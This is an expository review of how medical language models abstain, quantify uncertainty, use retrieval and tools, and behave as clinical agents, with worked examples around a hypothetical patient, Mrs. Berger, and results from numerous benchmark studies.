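Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low. A developer can have the software withhold uncertain answers, or can rely on the model itself to decline. Researchers test the second approach by giving models questions the models should decline.

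In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38.2% of the questions and GPT-5 for 19.2%. The models answered the rest incorrectly, since all the other options were wrong.

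GPT-5's stated confidence was more useful than GPT-4o's, although GPT-5 looks worse by this measure. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. Wrong answers with a confidence above 80% made up 18.6% of GPT-5's responses and 42.8% of GPT-4o's. A product that withheld every answer at or below 80% would let through fewer than half as many errors with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o. But it would probably also withhold many of GPT-5's right answers to the original questions, because the model's average confidence on those was barely above 80%.

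The wording of the added option may have discouraged abstention. A question whose correct option is missing can still contain all the information needed to answer it, so "insufficient information" isn't quite true. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) instead used "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models in the prompt that the answer might not be listed. Newer models still chose a wrong option 6% to 18% of the time on 100 questions from the American licensing exam, and 25% to 41% of the time on 200 MedMCQA questions. These rates are much lower than the earlier ones, but the improvement can't be credited to the models alone because the option and the prompt also changed.

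Patients don't give a chatbot a list of options, so Afrasyab also deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A safe reply would point out the gap, ask a question or express uncertainty. Models from other companies judged each model's replies. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer anyway in 8% of its replies, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest error rate on the multiple-choice test and the highest on this one, so results in one format may be a poor guide to abstention in the other.

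The choice of judge also changed the results. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, its rate was 14% instead of 30%. On a sample of 50 replies, the four AI judges rated 66% to 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70%. The deletions were crude, and many prompts in the sample could still be answered without the missing text. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a vendor that uses its own model to judge abstention may make its results look better than they are.

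Machcha and colleagues measured separately how missing information and an option to abstain affect a model's uncertainty. They used a model to remove key details from exam questions, and in other versions they added an option to abstain. For most models, adding the option raised uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Part of that rise may be mechanical, because the model's probability is spread over one more answer. Even so, if a model's uncertainty hardly changes when key facts are missing, it is a poor guide to when the model should abstain.

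Extra training can help models recognize diagnostic uncertainty in hospital records. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without extra training scored 5.7% on this task, while versions with it scored 59% to 66%. Those versions still got at least a third of the judgments wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a target of 90%, the procedure has four steps:

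1. Collect calibration cases with known answers, and record the probability *p* that the model gives to each right answer.
2. Score each case as 1 − *p*, so that a high score means the model gave the right answer little probability.
3. Find the threshold that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. With 99 cases, this is the 90th-lowest score.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

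Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For Mrs. Berger, the model gives 55% to restarting now, 30% to waiting a week, 10% to waiting a month and 5% to stopping for good. The set therefore contains restarting now and waiting a week. A product could display a recommendation when the set has one answer and pass the case to a clinician when it has more.

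The guarantee is that the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time:

*P*(right answer is in the set) ≥ 0.90.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a poor model produces larger sets of answers. But it is an average over all cases and may not hold for each kind of case. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 cases produce a single answer, and 80 of those answers are wrong. If 20 of the other 400 sets miss the right answer, the sets include the right answer in 90% of cases overall, but a doctor who acts on the single answers will be wrong about 13% of the time.

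The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same population as the calibration cases. Suppose a hospital calibrates the system on patients of whom 90% have one disease and 10% have several. The sets contain the right answer for 92% of the first group and 72% of the second, which averages 90%. The hospital then moves the system to a geriatric ward, where half the patients have several diseases. With the same model and threshold, the average falls to 82%. The output would not reveal the drop, so the hospital would have to recalibrate with cases from the new ward.

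Testoni and Calixto found that a system can miss its target even without a deliberate change of population. They aimed for 90% with three 70-billion-weight models, using a version of the method that estimates probabilities from 20 sampled answers. DeepSeek-R1 reached 93.8%, but Llama 3.1 reached only 85.5%. A medical version of Llama 3 reached 90.1% overall but only 86.2% on infectious diseases. Llama 3.1's sets were also the smallest, averaging 1.08 answers, so its results would have looked the most decisive.

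### Errors avoided and cases passed on

A system can avoid every error by passing every case to a clinician, so its accuracy on the cases it does answer means little without the share it withheld. In 2023, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* reported that Flan-PaLM reached 82.5% accuracy on the remaining licensing-exam questions after withholding the 45% of answers on which its 41 samples agreed least.

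The table shows what the gains in the pre-registered study could mean for a clinic. It applies the gains measured for two of the datasets to 2,000 cases, assuming the model is right 70% of the time.

| Cases withheld | Errors that reach the user | Errors passed to clinicians | Right answers passed to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| A random half | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Least certain half, emergency task | 257 | 343 | 657 |
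| Least certain half, long records | 198 | 402 | 598 |

On the emergency task, clinicians would review 1,000 cases and find only 43 more errors than by picking cases at random. On the long records, they would find 102 more. In both examples, most of the withheld answers would have been right, and many errors would still reach the user.

If missing an error does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, the system should send any case with more than a 5% chance of error for review. Entropy is not a probability of error, so the developer first has to measure how often answers at each level of entropy are wrong, using cases like those the product will handle.

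When a model withholds an answer, someone also has to be available to take over the question. If Mrs. Berger reports black stools to a chatbot at night and it replies only that it is unsure, that reply may delay her care as much as a wrong answer would. To abstain safely when a patient is at home, the chatbot has to tell her where to get help and how soon.

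## What retrieval changes

Retrieval augmentation lets a language model use outside sources as well as what it learned in training. If Mrs. Berger's chatbot looks up a current guideline on bleeding ulcers, it can draw on advice published after its training ended, and her doctor can check the source. Retrieval works well when it finds something the model did not know. In a 2026 test on rare cases, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 56% to as much as 82%. On questions that models already answer well, retrieval has often made little difference and sometimes made the answers worse.

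### From guideline to cited answer

A developer first splits the documents into passages. One widely used collection of 18 medical textbooks is split into passages of at most 1,000 characters. Short passages help the software find the relevant paragraph in a long guideline, but splitting can separate a rule from its conditions. If one passage gives the reduced apixaban dose of 2.5 mg and the next lists the patients who need it, a search that returns only the first could lead the model to halve Mrs. Berger's dose.

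The software then searches the passages. Keyword search looks for words that the question and the passage share, and gives rare words more weight. Search by meaning converts the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|).

Retrieval can match a question about a "blood thinner" to a passage about anticoagulants. It can fill gaps in what the model learned, but it may find nothing relevant, or something on the wrong subject. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The search returned texts about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model described her.

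Next, the software ranks the passages and keeps the top few for the model. A common way to combine keyword search with search by meaning is to give each passage 1/(60 + *r*) points from each list, where *r* is its position there. A passage that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317. One that comes first in one list and tenth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, and ranks lower. None of these formulas includes a publication date, so an outdated ulcer guideline whose wording is closer to the question can rank above its replacement.

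The software inserts the chosen passages into the model's input. The model can then copy a dose instead of recalling it, but irrelevant passages can change how it interprets the question. Kim and colleagues tested two models on a patient's question about how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both correctly gave the length of the illness, but when the input included retrieved passages about past epidemics, both gave the length of the flu season.

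The model may ignore the right passage or misread one when it writes its answer. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly judged a 28 ng/mL level of the hormone prolactin to be normal, but with retrieval it called that level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the case.

Finally, the model cites its sources. A doctor can check the advice against a linked passage, but not against an invented reference. However, the advice can still be stronger than the source supports. For example, a chatbot might write that doctors should restart apixaban within a week, citing a guideline that says only that they may consider it.

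### How often the steps fail

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check these steps separately. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024, answered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style cases, with and without retrieval. For each question, the software fetched 16 passages from a collection that included research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported a fact that a correct answer had to contain.

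| | Patients' questions | Exam-style cases |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% |
| Essential facts that the passages covered | 40% | 26% |

Overall, only 22% of the passages were relevant. The researchers think the exam-style cases did worse because their many details about history and symptoms make the search harder. A doctor's description of Mrs. Berger would include the same kind of detail.

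The models also chose poorly among the passages they received. On average, a question had about 3.5 relevant passages, and GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Overall, 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant ones. For Llama, 43% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant, and it cited 28% of the relevant ones.

Retrieval did not make the answers more accurate. The share of GPT-4o's answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop amounts to 12 answers in 200, and the models generated their answers with random sampling, so chance may explain part of it. The share of essential facts covered also fell, by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 0.4 for GPT-4o.

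Some of these omissions occurred even though the search had retrieved a passage supporting the missing fact. For essential facts supported by a retrieved passage that GPT-4o did not cite, its coverage fell from 65.3% without retrieval to 60.6% with it. The other passages apparently distracted the model from facts it would otherwise have included.

Kim and colleagues then tested two fixes: a filter that removed irrelevant passages, and a step that had the model draft an answer and used the draft as a new search query. The second fix raised the share of passages that the filter rated relevant from 13% to 32%. Together, the fixes raised Llama's accuracy on the MedMCQA exam questions from 52.8% to as much as 64.8%. GPT-4o improved by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 points on a harder collection, but not on the three collections where it already did well. These are the best results from six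 settings for the number of passages, so a hospital that had to choose the setting in advance might gain less. The filter also needed training on the experts' judgments. When GPT-4o was used as a filter without that training, it kept only about a third of the relevant passages.

Newer search methods can do much better in a small library. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had a language model read one-line summaries of the sections in four clinical guidelines and select which sections to fetch. DeepSeek V4 Flash selected about four sections on average, and 91.9% of the time these included the one the question was based on. Search by meaning found it 79.7% of the time with five sections, and keyword search 72.5%. A hospital with a short list of approved guidelines could use this method, but it would be hard to apply to the 24 million articles that Kim and colleagues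 searched.

### Accuracy with and without retrieval

Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues introduced MIRAGE, a benchmark of five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, and tested 41 combinations of document collections, search methods and models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieval in these tests improved accuracy by up to 18% over asking the model to reason step by step.

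Nourbakhsh and colleagues found much smaller effects in five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Across ten question sets, four search methods and four document collections, retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. It sometimes lowered scores on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the collection. The choice of language model mattered far more than the search method or documents.

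The source of the documents also made surprisingly little difference. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 86.5% with passages from Yahoo Answers, a public question-and-answer site, and 83.6% with medical textbooks. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use evidence. The expert evaluation suggests that another obstacle is poor search, which can leave a model without the passages it needs. The accuracy figures also need some caution, because Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval scored 80.8% on MedMCQA in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' tests but 52.8% in those by Kim and colleagues. The two teams must have prompted or scored it very differently.

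Other controlled comparisons from 2026 had mixed results. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested 4-billion-parameter models on 1,273 licensing-exam questions. Extra medical training significantly improved accuracy, but retrieval did not. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model that could search in several rounds rose from 72.8% to 78.6% on question sets from MIRAGE, though this result comes from a single run.

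A simple calculation helps explain why results differ so much. If a model is right in a share *a* of cases without retrieval, and retrieval corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *b* of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = *f* × (1 − *a*) − *b* × *a*.

Suppose retrieval corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 4% of right ones wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 13 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 0.6 points because it has few errors to correct. GPT-4o fits this pattern. It scored 92.2% on licensing-exam questions without retrieval, and standard retrieval lowered its accuracy no matter how many passages it was given.

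The largest gain for a recent strong model came on questions it often got wrong without retrieval. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 639 questions based on published reports of unusual patients whose care fell outside standard guidelines. Each question described the patient up to the decisive step and asked what to do next. The researchers changed details such as age, or added an unrelated illness, so that the question no longer matched the report exactly. Physicians checked every question. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly, and models specialized in medicine reached at most 42%. With retrieval from 53,617 case reports, GPT-5.2 answered up to 82% correctly.

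This test favored retrieval because the collection included the reports the questions were based on. A doctor with a truly new case would have no such report to find. The answer counted as correct was what one team did for one patient, which might not be the best treatment for others. Even when Lee and colleagues gave the models the right report directly, they still made many errors, so better search alone would not have solved the problem.

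Kim and colleagues suggest retrieving documents only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient. This could avoid turning right answers into wrong ones, but the product would need a reliable sign of what the model doesn't know. Disagreement between repeated answers is one possible sign, though it is weak on some clinical tasks.

### Whether the source supports the claim

In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, which automatically checks whether the web sources that models cite when answering medical questions support their claims. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, at least half of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

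In a stricter test in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to attach a short, word-for-word quote to every claim, so that a doctor could check the answer without opening another document. The models answered 222 questions written from four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and all received the same retrieved sections. Software checked whether each quote appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported every point of the claim. The table shows the share of all claims that passed each check. The third column also counts claims for which a further search of the same sections found the missing evidence, and the last shows the results with a new prompt.

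| Model | Has a word-for-word quote | Quote fully supports the claim | Supported after a further search | Quote fully supports the claim, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
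| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |

Of the 645 Claude Opus 5 claims with a valid quote, 399 had partial support, two had no support, and none were contradicted by their quotes, so the 37.1% does not mean that most of its claims were false. In one example, it advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention the 12th week. That detail may be correct, but a doctor can't confirm it from the quote.

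The further search shows that the models had usually read the missing evidence but not quoted it, partly because the prompt asked for a short quote. When the researchers asked instead for a quote that supported every point, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which made more points that needed support. Sentence length explains only part of the gap between the models, because even for claims under 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotes gave full support 59% of the time, against 81% for GPT-5.4.

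Some of the other mismatches are more serious than a missing detail. A claim can change "may" to "should", or extend advice for patients with diabetes to everyone. Forty of Claude Opus 5's claims and 14 of GPT-5.4's made a recommendation sound stronger than the quote did. The further search did not cover these claims, so another passage in the guidelines might still support some of them.

The exact percentages depend on which model judges the claims. Two of the researchers labeled 70 claims by hand and agreed with the main judge on about 90% of them. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, only 64% of GPT-5.4's quoted claims were rated fully supported, compared with 77% with the main judge, but GPT-5.4 still scored far above Claude Opus 5. The questions favored the models because every answer was in the guidelines.

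People also add information that their sources don't contain. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of cancer research with the original abstracts. By its measure, 40.6% of the statements in plain-language summaries written by people lacked support in the abstract, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries written by language models. The researchers, some of whom worked for the drug company Pfizer, think the human writers added context for lay readers. The two sets covered different papers and had different purposes, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were more accurate.

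A claim can also be wrong even when its source supports it. If the chatbot correctly quotes an outdated guideline, its advice to Mrs. Berger passes the check but may still harm her.

### When the supplied text is wrong

A model that relies on the documents it receives can also repeat their errors. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of models and reasoning settings on 10,932 medical questions, adding to each question a false sentence that supported one wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% without the false sentence to 38.0% with it, and 51.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

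The models did much better when the prompt included true information alongside the false. In a second version, the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option and a false one for every wrong option. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text, though 18.7% of the answers that had been right still became wrong. For GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning, the share of right answers that became wrong fell from 36.1% with a single false sentence to 4.2% with the full set of true and false sentences. A product that retrieves several independent sources may therefore be safer than one that relies on the single best match, provided at least one source is right.

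False sentences were most persuasive when they looked official. Those that imitated a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure changed 69.5% of right answers, and plain statements without a source changed 65.2%. Statements presented as the patient's own belief changed only 18.5%. Invented exceptions to a rule were especially effective, changing 64.1%. For Mrs. Berger, such an exception might be that patients with a recent bleed need only half the usual apixaban dose. Retrieved passages usually look official, so a wrong one may easily mislead a model.

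More reasoning did not reliably help. It made GPT-5.4 slightly more resistant, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 65.0% of its right answers at high reasoning effort and 61.7% at low. A warning that the added text might be false reduced the losses by 10 to 14 points in the three models tested with it.

Web search helped much more, at least in a strong model. On a set of very difficult questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its right answers without search, but only 16.1% when it could search for and check evidence. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search. Retrieval can therefore correct false information as well as introduce it, but the model has to identify which source is wrong.

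These rates don't estimate how often retrieval misleads a model in practice. The researchers had a language model write each false sentence for a particular question and placed it directly in the prompt. A well-kept medical library would rarely contain such a sentence. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged the original answer still clearly correct in 84% of cases, so a few of the changed answers may have been reasonable. Still, the size of the effect is a good reason to remove outdated guidelines from the library instead of trusting the model to notice them.

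### Effects on the four failures

**Confabulation.** Retrieval can make invented references rare if the model keeps to the passages it receives. In the expert evaluation, about 90% of GPT-4o's references came from the retrieved passages. The experts could not trace 13% of the rest, or about 1% of all its references. Llama 3.1 8B took 38% of its references from elsewhere, and the experts could not trace 77% of those, or about 29% of all its references. Retrieval reduces false statements only when it finds relevant passages. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

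**Inconsistent answers.** Giving a model the same passages every time could make its advice more stable. OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature, was the most consistent product in the test by Landon and colleagues, but they did not test it without its search, so its consistency may have another cause. Retrieval also adds sources of variation. A patient who writes "Eliquis" may get different passages from one who writes "blood thinner", and an update to the library can change the advice even when the model stays the same. Even with identical passages, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported ranged from 37.1% to 43.4% over three runs.

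**Bias.** There is little evidence on whether retrieval changes how a model treats different patients, because the comparisons above measured only accuracy and support for claims. Retrieval could plausibly reduce or increase bias. If it supplies a clear dosing rule, the model could rely less on stereotypes. But if the software includes Mrs. Berger's race or the word "noncompliant" in its search, it may retrieve different passages for her than for an otherwise identical patient. A counterfactual test of a medical product therefore has to include the search and compare the retrieved passages as well as the answers.

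**Miscalibrated confidence.** These studies did not compare stated confidence with accuracy, so evidence is thin here too. Citations could make overconfidence more harmful because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, readers often take a citation as proof. Retrieval could also make disagreement between repeated answers less useful as a warning. If the software fetches the same outdated guideline for all ten runs, the model may give the same wrong advice ten times, which turns an arbitrary error into a systematic one. To detect this, the software would have to repeat the search with different wording or sources, not just generate the answer again.

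## What tools change

Retrieval gives a language model text to read, while tools such as calculators and record systems do part of the model's task. Tools help most when the task has an exact procedure. In one evaluation, medical calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 64% to 4.8%. The gains have been much smaller on diagnostic cases, where no program can compute the answer. Tools also let a model take actions, such as filing orders. In a September 2026 study, small models given identical inputs often filed different orders.

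### A tool call, step by step

The developer gives the model a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. If Mrs. Berger's doctor asks an agent to check her kidney function before she restarts apixaban, the model chooses the calculator by writing its name in a fixed format, one token at a time, and fills in the inputs from her record. Ordinary software recognizes this text as a request, runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's input. The model then interprets the number and continues its answer. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counts the log of such calls as a benefit of tools, because a reviewer can use it to trace how the agent reached a result.

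A common estimate of kidney function is the Cockcroft-Gault equation for creatinine clearance:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × *k* / (72 × creatinine),

where age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL, and *k* is 1 for men and 0.85 for women. Mrs. Berger is 74 and weighs 70 kg. Suppose her creatinine was 0.9 last year and is 1.4 today. Her clearance is then 39 mL/min. A calculator will always do this arithmetic correctly, but three other errors remain possible.

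| Error | Clearance (mL/min) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | She restarts the usual 5 mg |
| Wrong formula: the factor for women is missing | 46 | Her kidneys seem healthier than they are |
| Wrong value: last year's creatinine | 61 | The decline since last year goes unnoticed |
| Misread result: the model halves her dose because 39 is low | 39 | She gets half the dose she needs |

The last error is easy to make because a clearance of 39 is low. But the American labelling bases its rule for halving the dose on the creatinine level, not the clearance, and 1.4 is below the threshold of 1.5.

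*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a case in which the model GLM-4.7 used the wrong input value. A 51-year-old man had a creatinine of 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The question required the second value, but the model used the first, which raised his estimated clearance from 30 to 61 mL/min. Without tools, the same model also calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. A calculator would have prevented the arithmetic error but not the use of the wrong creatinine value.

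### Formulas, code and calculators

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most widely used test of medical calculation. In each of its 1,047 questions, the model must use a patient note to work out the result of one of 55 calculators. Most numerical answers count as right if they are within 5% of the reference answer, but point-based scores must match exactly. GPT-4 got 20.8% right when it answered directly, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when it was also shown a worked example of the same calculation.

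When GPT-4 reasoned without an example, 35% of all its answers had their first error in the formula or scoring rule, 19% in a value taken from the note, and 8% in the arithmetic. Perfect arithmetic alone would have raised its accuracy to about 46%. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it reached 48.5%, close to that estimate. The estimate is only approximate because GPT-4 also classified the errors, and a manual check found that 89% of its classifications were correct.

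Supplying the formula helped much more. Krohn-Grimberghe added each calculator's specification to the prompt, which raised GLM-4.6V's accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5% on a revised version of the test. GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions. Both models could run code with or without the specification, so the gain came mainly from not relying on their recall of the formula.

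A ready-made calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which calculators reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% for LLaMA-based agents. Calculators also worked better than document search or code alone. Even with calculators, the LLaMA-based agents made more than three times as many errors as the GPT-based agents, so the choice of language model still mattered.

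The calculator itself can be wrong. *AgentMD* describes a system that used language models to build more than 2,000 calculators from research abstracts. In a manual evaluation, a sample of 100 calculators passed 91.6% of the tests of their code. A faulty calculator causes a systematic error because it turns the same correct input into the same wrong result every time.

### When the answer key is wrong

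Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the programs behind MedCalc-Bench. One error, a misspelled variable name, gave patients with liver disease no points for it in a score of long-term illnesses. A model that calculated the score correctly would therefore have lost marks.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues at Stanford (2025) estimate that at least 27% of the original benchmark's reference answers are wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract values from the notes, and in one case it apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin. Another question required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, although the patient's was low.

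The team had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer with web search and code, and accepted a new answer when at least four essentially agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

In February 2026, the team tested four leading models with search and code. The models scored 63% to 69% against the original answers and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised ones. The revised scores may be somewhat too high, because a model with the same tools had produced most of the new answers and the tested models may share its mistakes. Even so, GPT-4's 2024 score of 37.9% is a poor guide to what current models can do with tools.

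Training on wrong reference answers can also make a model worse. The team trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original answers and one on the recalculated ones. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9% on the 50 cases that physicians had worked out.

### Agents on diagnostic cases

Diagnosis has no formula to look up, so tools might help less. Liu, Carrero and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) with OpenManus, an open-source agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files. They compared it with the language model it runs on, Llama 4, used alone. In one test, AgentClinic, the system questions a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. Another, MedAgentsBench, has 862 hard multiple-choice questions.

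| | Llama 4 alone | OpenManus |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, cases from exam questions | 51.4% | 48.1% |
| The same, with a medical prompt | – | 56.5% |
| The same, with a medical prompt and encouragement to use tools | – | 60.3% |
| MedAgentsBench | 23.2% | 30.3% |

Only the gain on MedAgentsBench was statistically significant, and GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% on that benchmark without an agent, so a hospital could have gained almost as much by choosing a different language model. On image-based cases in which the system had to request the image, the standard version of OpenManus scored 17.5%, compared with 30.0% for Llama 4 alone. Adding a medical image tool raised the agent's score to 29.2%, about the same as Llama 4 alone.

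In the best AgentClinic setup, the agent also used about 169,000 tokens and took 69 seconds per case, compared with 15,000 tokens and 32 seconds for Llama 4. On MedAgentsBench, it used about 100 times as many tokens. Liu and colleagues report that safeguards inside the agents filtered out 89.9% of fabrications, but that fabrications remained common.

These results are for one main agent system and a language model from 2025, so a newer agent could gain more. The contrast with calculators still makes sense, because a calculator supplies what the model lacks, while a web browser gives it more text to judge.

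### The same task, five times

An agent that works in a record system can do more harm than one that only answers questions, because it may place orders. MedAgentBench, a different test from the similarly named MedAgentsBench, gives agents 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system. Some tasks require the agent to record a measurement, refer the patient or order a drug. A second version of the agent had changed instructions and added examples, memory and tools, so it no longer had to write raw web requests. Using GPT-4.1, this version completed 91% of the tasks.

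The original MedAgentBench scores one attempt at each task, so it can't show whether an agent would act the same way again. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 of its tasks on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model attempted each task five times with identical inputs at each of two temperatures, 0.05 and 0.7, for 1,000 runs in all. They compared the orders as well as the scores. The table counts tasks, and every row below the first covers only tasks in which the agent placed an order in at least one run.

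| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Code, value, drug or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

With Llama at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks. In 22 of them, the benchmark marked every run as failed, so the score did not show that the agent had failed in different ways. More runs would probably increase the number of affected tasks, so it is better to compare studies by how often two runs of the same task disagree, which averaged 78% for this model and temperature.

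Some differences between runs would matter clinically. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for the upper value. Two others used the code for the lower value, but one entered 118 and the other entered 77. In a task about low magnesium, one run ordered a gram of magnesium and another recorded a measurement instead.

Missing orders are harder to notice. In the 26 tasks where Llama sometimes placed no order, 72 runs ended without one, 61 of them with a message that the agent had finished. Not all of these omissions were errors, because in some tasks a lab result determined whether an order was needed.

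Other orders went to the wrong address in the record system. When the researchers sent an identical order to both addresses on the real server, one accepted it and the other rejected it. MedAgentBench doesn't forward orders to its server and reports success for any order in a readable format, so an agent that used the wrong address would get no sign of the error.

The study shows that such differences occur when weak agents fail, but it doesn't show that they occur in capable agents. Its rates therefore don't apply to clinical agents in general. Both models had fewer than ten billion weights, and the researchers had compressed them to four bits per weight so that they could run on modest hardware. They tested no frontier model and used the original MedAgentBench setup, in which agents must write web requests themselves. The agents passed 18% to 31% of runs, compared with the 91% success rate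 of the second version. When an agent passed a task in all five runs, what it ordered never changed.

Compression does not fully explain the result. When the researchers repeated the Qwen runs at a temperature of 0.7 with eight bits per weight, orders no longer went to different addresses, but the number of tasks with an order missing in some runs rose from 4 to 12. Lowering the temperature reduced the differences between runs, but rounding can still make a shared server's output vary at a temperature of zero.

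### Errors over many steps

An agent's errors accumulate over a chain of steps. If *n* independent steps each succeed with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, all ten steps in a chain succeed about 82% of the time, roughly the same as for twenty steps at 99%. To reach 95% over ten steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and correct its errors. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of failed steps, and the agent then tries once more with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds with probability

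*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*.

| Share of failures caught | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 82% |
| Half | 99.0% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% |

Even if nothing checks the agent's work, the calculation can overstate the risk of failure, because failures may be concentrated in the same difficult cases. If every step failed on the same 2% of patients' records, the agent would still succeed on the other 98%. Some mistakes are also harmless, such as fetching a result that the agent never uses.

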